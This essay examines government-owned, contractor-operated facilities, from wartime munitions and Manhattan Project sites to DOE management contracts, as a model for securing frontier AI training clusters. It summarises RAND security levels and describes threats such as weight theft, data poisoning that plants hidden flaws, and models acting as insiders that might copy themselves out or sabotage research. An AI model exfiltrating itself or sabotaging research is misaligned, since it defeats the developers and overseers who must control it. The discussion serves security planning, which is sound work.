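# Government-owned, contractor-operated facilities as a model for secure frontier AI compute

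## What government-owned, contractor-operated means, and what a training cluster has to protect

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility, the government owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a private body runs it under contract. The United States built its wartime atomic bomb plants this way, and companies and universities still run most of its nuclear weapons sites and national laboratories for the Department of Energy (DOE). The *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) reports that those operators employ about 100,000 people and the department itself about 14,000.

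A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models in data centers they own or rent, and those companies may not be able to keep the strongest states from stealing the models. A newer question is whether the arrangement would also suit this work. The answer depends on what a training facility has to protect and what the government would add by owning it.

### Ownership, security and operation

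The term GOCO specifies who owns a facility and who operates it, but not who is responsible for its security. In a facility that holds secrets, somebody has to set the security rules, check that people follow them and decide whether the facility may open. Whoever does that is responsible for security, even if somebody else employs the guards.

The government has kept that role at American nuclear sites since the first years after the Second World War. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program before the Department of Energy existed, told Congress that its contractors ran operations while the Commission set the objectives and kept the controls it needed for security and safety. The Department of Energy still counts its oversight of site security among the features of this kind of contract.

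Ownership, responsibility for security and day-to-day operation can therefore sit with different bodies. Four combinations matter for AI.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who answers for security | Who runs it day to day | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, government-operated | Government | Government | Civil servants or military staff | A military laboratory such as the Naval Research Laboratory |
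| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) | Government | Government sets the rules and inspects; the operator carries them out | A company, university or joint venture | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Contractor-owned, contractor-operated, with a security clearance | Company | Company, under federal rules for classified work and federal inspection | Company | A defense firm's own cleared plant |
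| Private facility on leased federal land | Government owns the land; company owns the buildings and equipment | Company, plus whatever the lease requires | Company | A commercial data center on Department of Energy land |

In both a GOCO and a cleared private plant, a company does the work and federal officials inspect it. But at a cleared plant, federal authority covers only the classified information inside. A company's commercial models are not ordinarily classified, and the executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. In a GOCO, federal officials can use the contract to set security duties for the whole site.

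Leasing federal land changes much less, because the government becomes a landlord and the tenant remains largely responsible for its own security. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on private data centers in general, because the government has not designated the industry as critical infrastructure.

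The Department of Energy's form of GOCO contract is the management and operating contract, under which one contractor runs a whole site for the government. Federal procurement rules set out when an agency may use it. The work must need government facilities, for instance because of national defense or because private firms are unable or unwilling to use their own. The government must need an unusually close relationship with the operator on matters such as security. The work must also be largely separate from the operator's other business and last long enough that staff and tasks have to pass smoothly to the next operator. The Department of Energy is the only agency that has used this authority, though the Army has GOCO ammunition plants under other contract forms.

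A training cluster under attack from foreign intelligence services would easily justify a close security relationship between the government and the operator. Keeping the cluster's work separate from the operator's other business looks harder. A developer that trained models for the government would presumably want to use the same methods in the models it sells, and the same people would have the expertise for both.

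The term GOCO often appears alongside federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a research institution that a federal agency sponsors for long-term work on hard problems, and the designation doesn't determine who owns its buildings. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's laboratories are FFRDCs, and their operators work on government-owned sites. Ten other agencies sponsor 26 more, some of which occupy private offices. If Congress turned a frontier AI laboratory into an FFRDC, it would still have to decide who owned the computers.

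### What an attacker would want from a training cluster

A frontier training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train its most capable models. Each chip holds part of the model, processes part of the data and exchanges corrections with the other chips. This cycle repeats for weeks or months, and the system saves copies of the whole model along the way. Training produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights.

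RAND, a nonprofit research organization, focused its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Both models date from 2023. A thief avoids nearly all of that cost. To use a stolen model, the thief needs its architecture, or basic structure, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

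The size of the weight file helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. A defender can also limit how fast data leaves. Over a connection capped at one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to transfer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, proposes a physical cap of this kind around the "weight enclaves" that hold the model. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues admit that this might rule out training one model across several sites, and some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that such caps do not work and badly hamper legitimate use.

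Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and code that let a developer build a strong model more cheaply, are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes secrets spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give one away. The report identifies 44 ways of attacking these secrets, compared with 38 in RAND's earlier list for weights. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, in which few people know any whole secret and the groups that hold different secrets stay apart. To defend against the most capable states, it would add isolated facilities and limits on remote work and travel.

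The Task Force's secure network has no connection to the outside world, but it can include offices in places such as San Francisco as well as data centers, all under the same requirements. If the government bought only the building that houses the chips, it would not own the offices where researchers discuss their methods, and those offices may matter as much as the cluster.

Attackers can also target the chips, either by tampering with hardware before delivery or by getting into the building and attacking it there. Developers can encrypt data on its way to a chip, but the chip has to decrypt the data to compute with it. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips don't protect this data well enough. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the feature that isolates memory depends on a separate processor in the host computer, and the vendors' threat models leave out physical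 attacks. Better hardware takes years to develop, so a buyer who wants it has to approach the manufacturers long before the cluster opens.

Finally, an attacker might sabotage the training run, either by poisoning the training data so that the finished model contains a hidden flaw or by keeping the cluster from working. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft and explicitly excludes such sabotage, so its security levels do not fully specify what a training cluster needs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Sella Nevo, has since proposed a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. The Task Force also covers sabotage, but concedes that reliably detecting poisoned data is still an unsolved research problem. It treats the models themselves as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out or sabotage research, though its first draft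 contains no measures specific to that danger.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one of those classes and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
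|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
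| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority a state gives a particular target. RAND's SL4 covers attackers who can mount more than a hundred operations of that level a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations that the strongest states prioritize. The Task Force compares an SL5 operation to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

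RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that putting all its measures in place would "likely require assistance from the national security community". This was a considered but untested expert judgment. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also left government action out of scope, so it did not work out what the assistance should be.

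People who favor a larger government role sometimes cite this finding. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses it to support the claim that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government assistance, then considers a project under direct federal control. The claim is a reasonable summary of RAND, but assistance could mean intelligence about attackers or background checks on employees, neither of which requires government ownership.

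Security at private AI companies was well short of SL5 in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from that year, put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4, and cited an April incident in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Competition is part of the reason. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and one of RAND's security levels is among the examples.

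RAND has grown more optimistic about data centers that only run trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers could build such sites to SL5 today with proven technology. The sites would have fixed software, few outside connections and tightly controlled physical access. Training probably cannot work under those limits, because researchers keep changing the code, so RAND's 2024 judgment still looks like the better guide for a training cluster.

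Standards for training clusters are at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

How much government involvement that would take depends heavily on how staff are vetted. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) report in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a standard federal background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Nevo told them that SL5 rules would bind only the small groups who work directly on frontier models, which would shorten the queue for checks considerably. This argument is more convincing for weights than for algorithmic secrets, because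 many more people have to know the methods.

The Task Force has designed a private substitute for government clearances, with five tiers of vetting and monitoring, and its members regard it as the strongest version that companies can feasibly run by themselves. Under their draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would also accredit the facility, so the company would both operate the cluster and certify its security. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. The government could grant any of these without taking ownership of the building.

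## The wartime plants and the Atomic Energy Commission, 1940 to 1964

### Ammunition plants and leased factories

The American government had hired companies to run its plants before the Second World War. In the First World War, contractors ran dozens of government shipyards, and the explosives maker DuPont built and ran a huge gunpowder plant at Old Hickory, Tennessee. The government sold most of this capacity after 1918. When rearmament began, the country could make only about 30 tons of smokeless powder and 12 tons of TNT a day, according to the Army Joint Munitions Command's *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base* (2010).

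The Army's Ordnance Department, which procured weapons and ammunition, concluded that private investors would not build the explosives plants it needed, because the plants required very large tracts of land for safety and peacetime demand for their output was tiny. It therefore decided to build the plants at public expense and hire companies to run them. Planners from DuPont and Hercules, both powder companies, helped the department prepare from 1937 onward.

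DuPont received the first contract, for a smokeless powder plant in Indiana, and Hercules received another for a plant at Radford, Virginia. According to the Library of Virginia, Radford was estimated to cost $25 million and planned to produce 300,000 pounds of powder a day, five times the whole country's previous capacity. By December 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor, the Army had 22 plants under way. In 1941, Time magazine reported that the Ordnance Department had planned 63 plants since the previous June, at an estimated cost of $1.75 billion, and that 28 were already in production. The Army eventually built 84.

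Many of the operators had never made ammunition. Coca-Cola, Quaker Oats and the U.S. Rubber Company all ran munitions plants, because the Army valued experience in managing mass production above experience with explosives. Plants took nine to eleven months, on average, to go from a signed contract to first operations. Demand remained unpredictable under government ownership. The Army often told a plant to cut output a few months after production began, and it turned one nearly finished plant in Mississippi into a training center before converting it back. The public paid for that idle capacity, which would otherwise have been a private owner's expense.

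For aircraft, metals and synthetic rubber, the government mostly leased plants to the companies that ran them. In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year from an industry that had built about 30,000 in its history. He told the public it would be unfair to expect companies to pay for the new factories when a change abroad might end the orders within a year or two.

Officials then had to decide who would own government-funded factories. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* describes the deal that made the question urgent. A defense commission proposed that the government's Depression-era investment bank, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, lend the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright the full cost of an engine plant at 3 percent interest. Curtiss-Wright would repay the loan only out of the price the Army and Navy paid for each engine, and it would own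 the plant at the end. Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the bank, objected that the company would get a factory without risking anything.

Curtiss-Wright turned the loan down anyway. It feared that orders would stop before it had paid for the plant. Congress had also capped the company's profits at 8 percent of the contract price, and including the repayments in that price would have made its profits look larger.

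*Public Factories* (Dodge and Sitaraman, 2026) sets out Durr's case for public ownership. He argued that the government deserved to keep what it had paid for, that companies would have less chance to make large war profits, that officials could put plants where the war effort needed them, and that the government could choose to keep the plants afterward. In June 1940 Congress gave the bank the power to build and lease plants, and in August the bank set up the Defense Plant Corporation to do so.

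The corporation paid for a factory, kept title to it, and leased it to a company, usually at a nominal rent. The company ran the factory and bore the risk of running it badly, while the government bore the risk that nobody would want it in peacetime. Under a rival scheme, companies borrowed from banks to build their own plants, and the government repaid the banks in sixty monthly installments. Repayment began only after construction had finished and officials had issued a certificate, so neither the company nor the bank could count on it in advance. Companies came to prefer leasing, and Curtiss-Wright itself returned to the corporation for a lease.

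By 1945 the corporation had spent more than $9 billion on 2,300 projects, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*, and it owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity. Its plants accounted for 96 percent of American synthetic rubber.

Leased factories and Ordnance plants were both government-owned and contractor-operated, but American Affairs notes that a company with a lease had more freedom to run the plant as it saw fit than a company that operated an Army or Navy plant for a management fee. A government that owned a training cluster could likewise lease it to a developer or hire the developer to run it. Leasing would probably give officials less say over daily security.

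Durr had wanted the government to keep some factories after the war as a yardstick for judging private contractors. Industry leaders fought this, and other officials at the corporation had already written purchase options into the leases. The government recovered about 35 percent of what the corporation's facilities had cost. U.S. Steel paid less than a quarter of the original $200 million cost for the Utah steel plant it had run during the war. Dodge and Sitaraman, who want the government to build public factories again, still count the wartime program as a resounding success, and its output supports that judgment.

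The program's main justification applies only weakly to AI. Companies in 1940 would not pay for plants that might lose their only customer. AI developers and their suppliers already build data centers with private money because they expect commercial demand. The case for a government-owned cluster therefore has to rest mainly on security, which was an overriding concern at the plants and laboratories that built the atomic bomb.

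### The Manhattan Project's contracts

The Manhattan Project was the Army's program to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942. The Army organization under him, the Manhattan Engineer District, owned the major sites and hired companies and universities to run them.

| Site | Work | Wartime operator | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Reactors and chemical plants that made plutonium | DuPont | Costs plus a fee of one dollar |
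| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: Y-12 | Enriching uranium with magnets | Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary | Costs plus a fixed fee |
| Oak Ridge: K-25 | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers | Union Carbide | Costs plus a fixed fee |
| Oak Ridge: S-50 | Enriching uranium by thermal diffusion | Fercleve, a subsidiary of an engineering firm | Costs plus a fixed fee |
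| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | University of California | Costs and overhead, with no profit |

Oak Ridge also had a pilot reactor, X-10, which DuPont designed and built. The University of Chicago ran it until Monsanto took over in 1945.

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses the cost of the work and pays a fee agreed in advance. Nobody could have quoted a firm price for the wartime plants, because nothing like them had been built before. The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) told Congress that many of its contracts for running the major plants and laboratories were essentially unchanged from the Army's wartime contracts, so its description of their terms is a fair guide to the originals. Companies that ran production plants got their costs and an allowance for head-office expenses, sometimes as part of a fee, while universities generally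 took no fee. The government bore the special risks of the work and protected operators against liability in varying ways.

The people at these sites worked for the operators, and few of the scientists would have agreed to work for the government directly. The Army first planned to commission the Los Alamos scientists as officers, but several leading physicists, including Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected, and the Army never carried out the plan. In *GOCO History in DOE*, W. Kenneth Davis, the Commission's head of reactor development in the 1950s, thought that even in wartime the project could hardly have recruited the managers, scientists and engineers it needed if they had been required to become government employees.

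### DuPont's one-dollar fee

Groves wanted DuPont for the plutonium work because the company designed, built and ran its own plants. DuPont hesitated because, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, an official history of the firm's role, the physics lay far outside its experience and it was already short of technical staff. Its engineers reviewed the research for a week and estimated that regular production might begin in 1945 if every assumption turned out well, which they thought unlikely. Groves told the company's leaders that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer, and they accepted in December 1942.

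DuPont's reputation shaped the terms of its contract. In the 1930s a Senate committee under Gerald Nye had investigated the profits of arms makers in the First World War and drawn particular attention to DuPont's. Critics called such firms "merchants of death", and the committee wanted a government monopoly on making munitions. In a 1936 Gallup poll, 82 percent of respondents supported a ban on making munitions for private profit. Congress did neither, but DuPont's leaders remembered the episode. They refused to profit from the bomb and limited the fee to one dollar. The government received all patent rights and in return covered DuPont against any losses or liabilities from the work.

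DuPont also insisted on complete control. The University of Chicago physicists who had developed the reactor design became its advisers, and relations were tense at first. DuPont's caution proved useful in September 1944, when the first Hanford reactor started up and then shut down on its own within about a day. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing neutrons needed to sustain it. The physicists' design had called for about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers had added 504 more as a margin. With fuel in the extra tubes, the reactor produced enough neutrons to overcome the effect.

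DuPont put the plutonium work in a separate division, called TNX, for security and administrative reasons. The separation was easy because DuPont had no commercial use for plutonium. Federal rules still treat such separation as a feature of management and operating contracts.

In September 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender, DuPont asked Groves to find another operator for Hanford and promised to stay only until October 31, 1946. Groves called the decision "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint". The Secretary of War pleaded with DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, who refused, so the government had to find another operator even though it owned every building at Hanford. Carpenter had said from the beginning that the company did not intend to stay in atomic weapons. Its one-dollar fee had protected it from any charge of profiteering but gave it no financial reason to stay,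 and its engineers had other work to return to.

### Groves's security system and the spies inside it

Groves kept the Army in charge of security. His officers decided who could work on the project, and he had his own counterintelligence detachment to watch for leaks. His main rule was compartmentalization. Tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge and Hanford made uranium and plutonium without knowing what the materials were for. Some scientists resented the rule. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first proposed the bomb, complained that it slowed the work by keeping people from learning about discoveries relevant to their own problems.

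At Los Alamos, by contrast, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that the people who designed the bomb had to be able to talk to one another, and he held a weekly meeting at which the scientific staff discussed the laboratory's problems. To make up for this openness, the Army isolated the whole laboratory by fencing and guarding the site, censoring the mail and listening in on telephone calls.

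At least four people passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside this system, and their access varied widely.

- **Klaus Fuchs**, a German-born physicist and Communist, came with the British scientific mission in late 1943. He worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion in New York, then joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos in August 1944. There he studied implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. His work gave him a view of almost the whole design, and he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.
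- **Theodore Hall**, a physicist whom Los Alamos recruited from Harvard at 18, worked on implosion experiments. He approached Soviet agents while on leave in New York in October 1944 and told them about the implosion method.
- **David Greenglass** was an Army machinist in the Los Alamos workshops. He saw molds for the explosive charges and passed on rough sketches of them, but had little understanding of the physics.
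- **George Koval** was a soldier who monitored radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a Monsanto-run site in Dayton, Ohio, which prepared polonium for the device that triggered the bomb. His job took him into areas that were closed to most workers. He had lived in the Soviet Union for much of the 1930s and trained there as a chemist, which the Army missed.

Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could reveal. It did little to restrain Fuchs, because a theorist working on the design needed to know how the parts fitted together, and Koval's safety duties took him across compartments that confined other workers. Any compartmentalized laboratory will have a few jobs that require such broad access.

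Hiring companies and universities to run the sites does not seem to have caused the leaks. Greenglass and Koval were soldiers whom the Army had assigned to their posts. Fuchs worked for the British government, and Groves's officers had relied on British assurances about him. Only Hall was on an operator's staff when he began to spy, and the Army was responsible for clearing him too. The government had kept the job of deciding whom to trust and did it badly. However, investigators may have missed other spies, including some employed by contractors, so this comparison is less conclusive than it looks.

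After the war, American codebreakers read wartime Soviet cables that exposed Fuchs and Greenglass, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The public learned about Hall only in the 1990s and about Koval in 2007, when Russia honored him. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two, although its own scientists could have built a bomb without help.

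The four mostly gave away knowledge, such as how implosion worked, how large the parts were, and which approaches had succeeded. This knowledge resembles an AI laboratory's algorithmic secrets much more than its model weights. A limit on outgoing data would not stop someone like Fuchs from leaving with what he knew.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Army had built the system for a wartime emergency. After a long argument over military control, Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and the Commission took over the plants and laboratories in January 1947.

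The Act made the government the sole owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It also gave the Commission ownership of the plants that could make such material in quantity, so private companies could no longer own them. The Army had owned the wartime plants because the project required it, but now the law required government ownership.

The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would be safe. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a document is secret, whereas Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody creates it. The definition makes no exception for private scientists who never worked for the government. The maximum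 penalty for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States was death.

Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret", and the courts have barely tested it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article, based on public sources and interviews, on how the hydrogen bomb worked. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the law can stop people from publishing a secret they worked out for themselves.

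AI has no equivalent. Buying a data center would not let officials classify a company's training methods unless the government also acquired control of those methods or Congress passed a new law.

### Why the Commission kept its contractors

The Act allowed the Commission to run the plants with its own employees or through contractors. The Senate committee that drafted it supported management contracts as a way to combine a government monopoly with the free enterprise system and to draw on industry's skill. The Commission said it kept the contractors because they were running the plants capably in 1947, and switching to government staff could have slowed or even stopped production. It later considered running new projects itself several times, and each time it decided that an experienced company would be faster and more efficient. The Commission gave these reasons while defending its own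 policy to Congress, and it had no government-run atomic plant for comparison.

The Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged the drawback that its operators were learning things about atomic energy that secrecy kept from their competitors. It tried to bring in more companies and to release whatever information it safely could. If the government picked a single AI developer to run a national cluster, that developer's rivals could object for the same reason. The problem would be more serious because the developer could use what it learned in its products right away.

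Much of the Commission's control came from a clause inherited from the Army that made all of an operator's work subject to the approval of a federal contracting officer. The Commission could use the clause to direct an operator closely or leave it largely alone, depending on the job and how far it trusted the operator. James Ramey, a commissioner, wrote in *Economy in Government Contracting* in 1964 that the Commission decided "what" and the contractor decided "how". Federal officials approved most subcontracts above $10,000 and salaries above $25,000. About 7,000 Commission employees supervised a program of some 135,000 people.

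The Commission also had to learn to supervise its operators without interfering too much. In 1947 the operator's staff, the Commission's staff and the government's auditors each checked the same vouchers, one item at a time. By 1949 the Commission had introduced an accounting system that treated its main operators like branches of a company, with the Commission as the head office. It advanced them money, required them to keep separate books for the atomic work, and audited whether their controls were sound.

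The government provided security measures that no operator could supply for itself. The law required the FBI to investigate people before they got access to Restricted Data. It checked about 200,000 people between January 1947 and the end of 1950, including the whole staff that the Commission had taken over from the Army. About 2,300 cases went to further review. The Commission cleared roughly 700 people, and the other 1,600 either left before a decision or failed to get clearance. The military stationed a garrison at Hanford in 1950, and aircraft within about 150 miles of the main sites had to file flight plans or risk interception. The Commission also studied the most vital plants for places where a saboteur with access could do serious damage.

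The wartime spies had all left the project before the Commission took over, so their cases cannot be used to judge the FBI checks. The system turned away or lost fewer than one person in a hundred, which could mean that it caught the right people or that it missed most of them. But the totals show that the government could vet a very large workforce in a few years when Congress required it.

### New operators and a second weapons laboratory

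General Electric replaced DuPont, which had wanted no profit, as the operator of Hanford in September 1946. General Electric wanted access to the technology and a chance to do research on nuclear power, and the government agreed to build it a laboratory near its base in Schenectady, New York. By 1951 a single contract covered Hanford, the Schenectady laboratory and the government-owned town of Richland, where General Electric ran the shops, houses and bus lines for 22,000 people.

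Sandia, the Albuquerque laboratory that turned bomb designs into usable weapons, began as a branch of Los Alamos. In 1948 the University of California decided it no longer wanted to run Sandia. In 1949 Truman wrote to the president of the telephone company AT&T, asking that the company run it as a service to the nation. AT&T agreed to do so without profit through its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. AT&T's president pointed out that the Justice Department was suing to break up the same combination of research and manufacturing that the government now wanted to use.

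DuPont returned in 1950, when the Commission needed reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina for an expanding weapons program. The company asked for full responsibility for design, construction and at least initial operation, and for a letter from Truman confirming that national security required the project. DuPont then ran the site until 1989. In the early Cold War, presidents could still persuade large companies to do unprofitable work, though nothing in the contracts guaranteed that they would. AT&T and DuPont were both mature businesses whose main markets were elsewhere.

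The Commission wanted its operators to compete even though they did not earn more for it. In 1953 its chairman told Congress that General Electric and DuPont could now compete in making plutonium, and Union Carbide and Goodyear in enriching uranium. Officials compared costs at the plants and used the results to set budgets and production schedules. Ramey credited this competition with much of the fall in costs over the following decade. At the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, the workforce fell from around 5,000 in 1958 to roughly 2,600 by 1964. Ramey also attributed such reductions to better technology, so his figures do not show how much competition contributed. As a commissioner, he also had an interest in defending the system.

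The same thinking led to a second weapons laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. He and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, pressed for a competing laboratory. The Commission's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, doubted that the country needed one and worried that it would draw talent away from Los Alamos. The Air Force backed Teller, and in September 1952 the Commission opened the new laboratory at a former naval air station in Livermore, California. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, badly underperformed, but by the end of the decade it had designed the compact warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, which made the case for a competitor look much stronger.

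The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore. The laboratories had separate staffs and directors, and they competed for weapons assignments from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government could therefore create rivalry in research without finding a second operator. That may matter for AI, where few companies could run a frontier cluster.

Ramey acknowledged that paying operators by cost gave them no profit motive to save money, but he argued that it also gave them no reason to cut corners on safety. By 1964 the Commission was testing a contract with General Electric at a Florida plant under which the fee rose if certain costs came in below target and fell if they went over. Officials had to watch for an operator that met its targets by neglecting maintenance on a plant it did not own.

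### Private reactors and private nuclear fuel

Companies were already challenging the government's monopoly in 1950, when several offered to finance reactors that would make both electricity and plutonium. The Commission had told Congress that contractor operation would prepare for the monopoly's eventual end by letting industry learn the technology.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and own reactors under license from the Commission, and to apply for access to Restricted Data they needed for civilian work. The government still owned the nuclear fuel and leased it to them, and in 1957 Congress added government backing for their accident liability. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened that year at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Commission owned the reactor, and the local utility owned the generating equipment and ran the whole station.

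In 1964 Congress allowed companies to own nuclear fuel as well. The Commission would enrich customers' uranium for a fee from 1969, but the enrichment plants and weapons work stayed in government hands. Ramey put the Commission's total investment in plant, equipment and real estate in 1964 at about $8 billion, and contractors still ran the facilities.

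## How a management and operating contract works

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, but its contracts with facility operators continued, first under the Energy Research and Development Administration and from 1977 under the Department of Energy. The name "management and operating contract" dates from a memorandum that the Secretary of Energy issued in October 1983.

A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that New Mexico could tax the companies that ran federal nuclear sites in the state. The operators had a good deal of autonomy, but they spent federal money on federal property under federal direction. The Court called their agreements "a unique species of contract", but held that the operators were separate from the government and therefore taxable.

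### The definition, and what the 2025 rewrite removed

Most federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that took effect in 1984. The Department of Energy asked for the FAR to include its contracts, and it did. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the FAR down to provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The Department of Energy's *Class Deviation Findings and Determination Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Part 17* (2025) put the shortened text into effect for the department's contracts on November 3, 2025, while the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the old version.

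Under the new text in *FAR Overhaul*, a management and operating contract is an agreement for a contractor to operate, maintain or support a facility on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the facility, which must do research, development, special production or testing. The facility must also primarily serve one or more of the agency's major programs. The old definition had nearly the same requirement, that the establishment be "wholly or principally devoted" to those programs.

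This definition covers facilities that the government controls but does not own, so an agency could in principle use this kind of contract for a training cluster in a building it leased. The facility must also mainly serve the agency's programs, so a cluster that a developer used mostly for its own products would not qualify.

The rewrite also deleted the tests for when an agency should use a management and operating contract. The one an AI developer would have found hardest to pass required the work to be largely separate from the operator's other business. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, called the tests unnecessary when it adopted the same text. Under the new text, officials need only deal adequately with conflicts of interest before they sign. However, the department's guide to these contracts still contains the old tests, and the department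 also enforces separation through the operator's corporate form.

Other limits remained after the rewrite. An agency needs authority from Congress to use the form at all. The head of the agency must personally authorize each contract in writing, and the contract must state the authorization on its face. The operator may not supervise government employees, decide basic government policy, or use police or regulatory powers, except to guard the site. An agency also may not use the form where renting out government property would work better. So if the government owned a cluster and a developer wanted to train its own models there, the proper arrangement might be a lease, like those of the Defense Plant Corporation in the Second World War.

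The agencies that maintain the FAR proposed a permanent version of these rules in September 2026. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, gives October 19 as the comment deadline and notes that the government has set no date for a final rule.

The same package could make it harder for the department to use management and operating contracts, which reimburse costs. An executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts the government's default, according to a memorandum from the FAR Council. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) reports that contracting officers would need new justifications and approvals for any other type. Unless officials exempt management and operating contracts, the department would presumably have to justify reimbursing costs in each one.

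The FAR only outlines these contracts. The detailed clauses come from the Department of Energy's supplement, *Part 970*, which covers classified information, conflicts of interest, directives, fees, labor relations, patents and data. This supplement has lagged behind the FAR rewrite. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in February 2026 still cited the old location of the federal definition. In June 2026, a Department of Energy (2026) notice updated a neighboring part, on negotiated contracts, to match the new FAR.

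Management and operating contracts have never been limited to nuclear work. The department and its predecessors also used them for a solar energy institute, three naval oil fields, the national petroleum reserve, a planned nuclear waste repository and a giant particle accelerator that Congress canceled during construction. Government lawyers wrote opinions approving their use for the oil fields and the petroleum reserve. The department later reviewed these contracts and cut their number from about 52 to 29. An agency could therefore use one for a new technology, provided that it had the legal authority and a continuing program for the facility to serve.

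### The company that signs

The Department of Energy generally requires the winning bidder to create a subsidiary that does nothing except run the site. The parent company guarantees the subsidiary's performance. The department says it requires a separate company because it has to share sensitive information with the operator and wants to control conflicts of interest. The subsidiary may take outside work only where the contract allows it, mostly through a program under which other agencies and customers pay for work at the laboratories.

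When the department changes operators, most of the workforce stays at the site and transfers to the new company. Unlike an ordinary customer, the department therefore looks after the pension and retirement medical plans, reviews executives' pay, and gets involved in labor relations.

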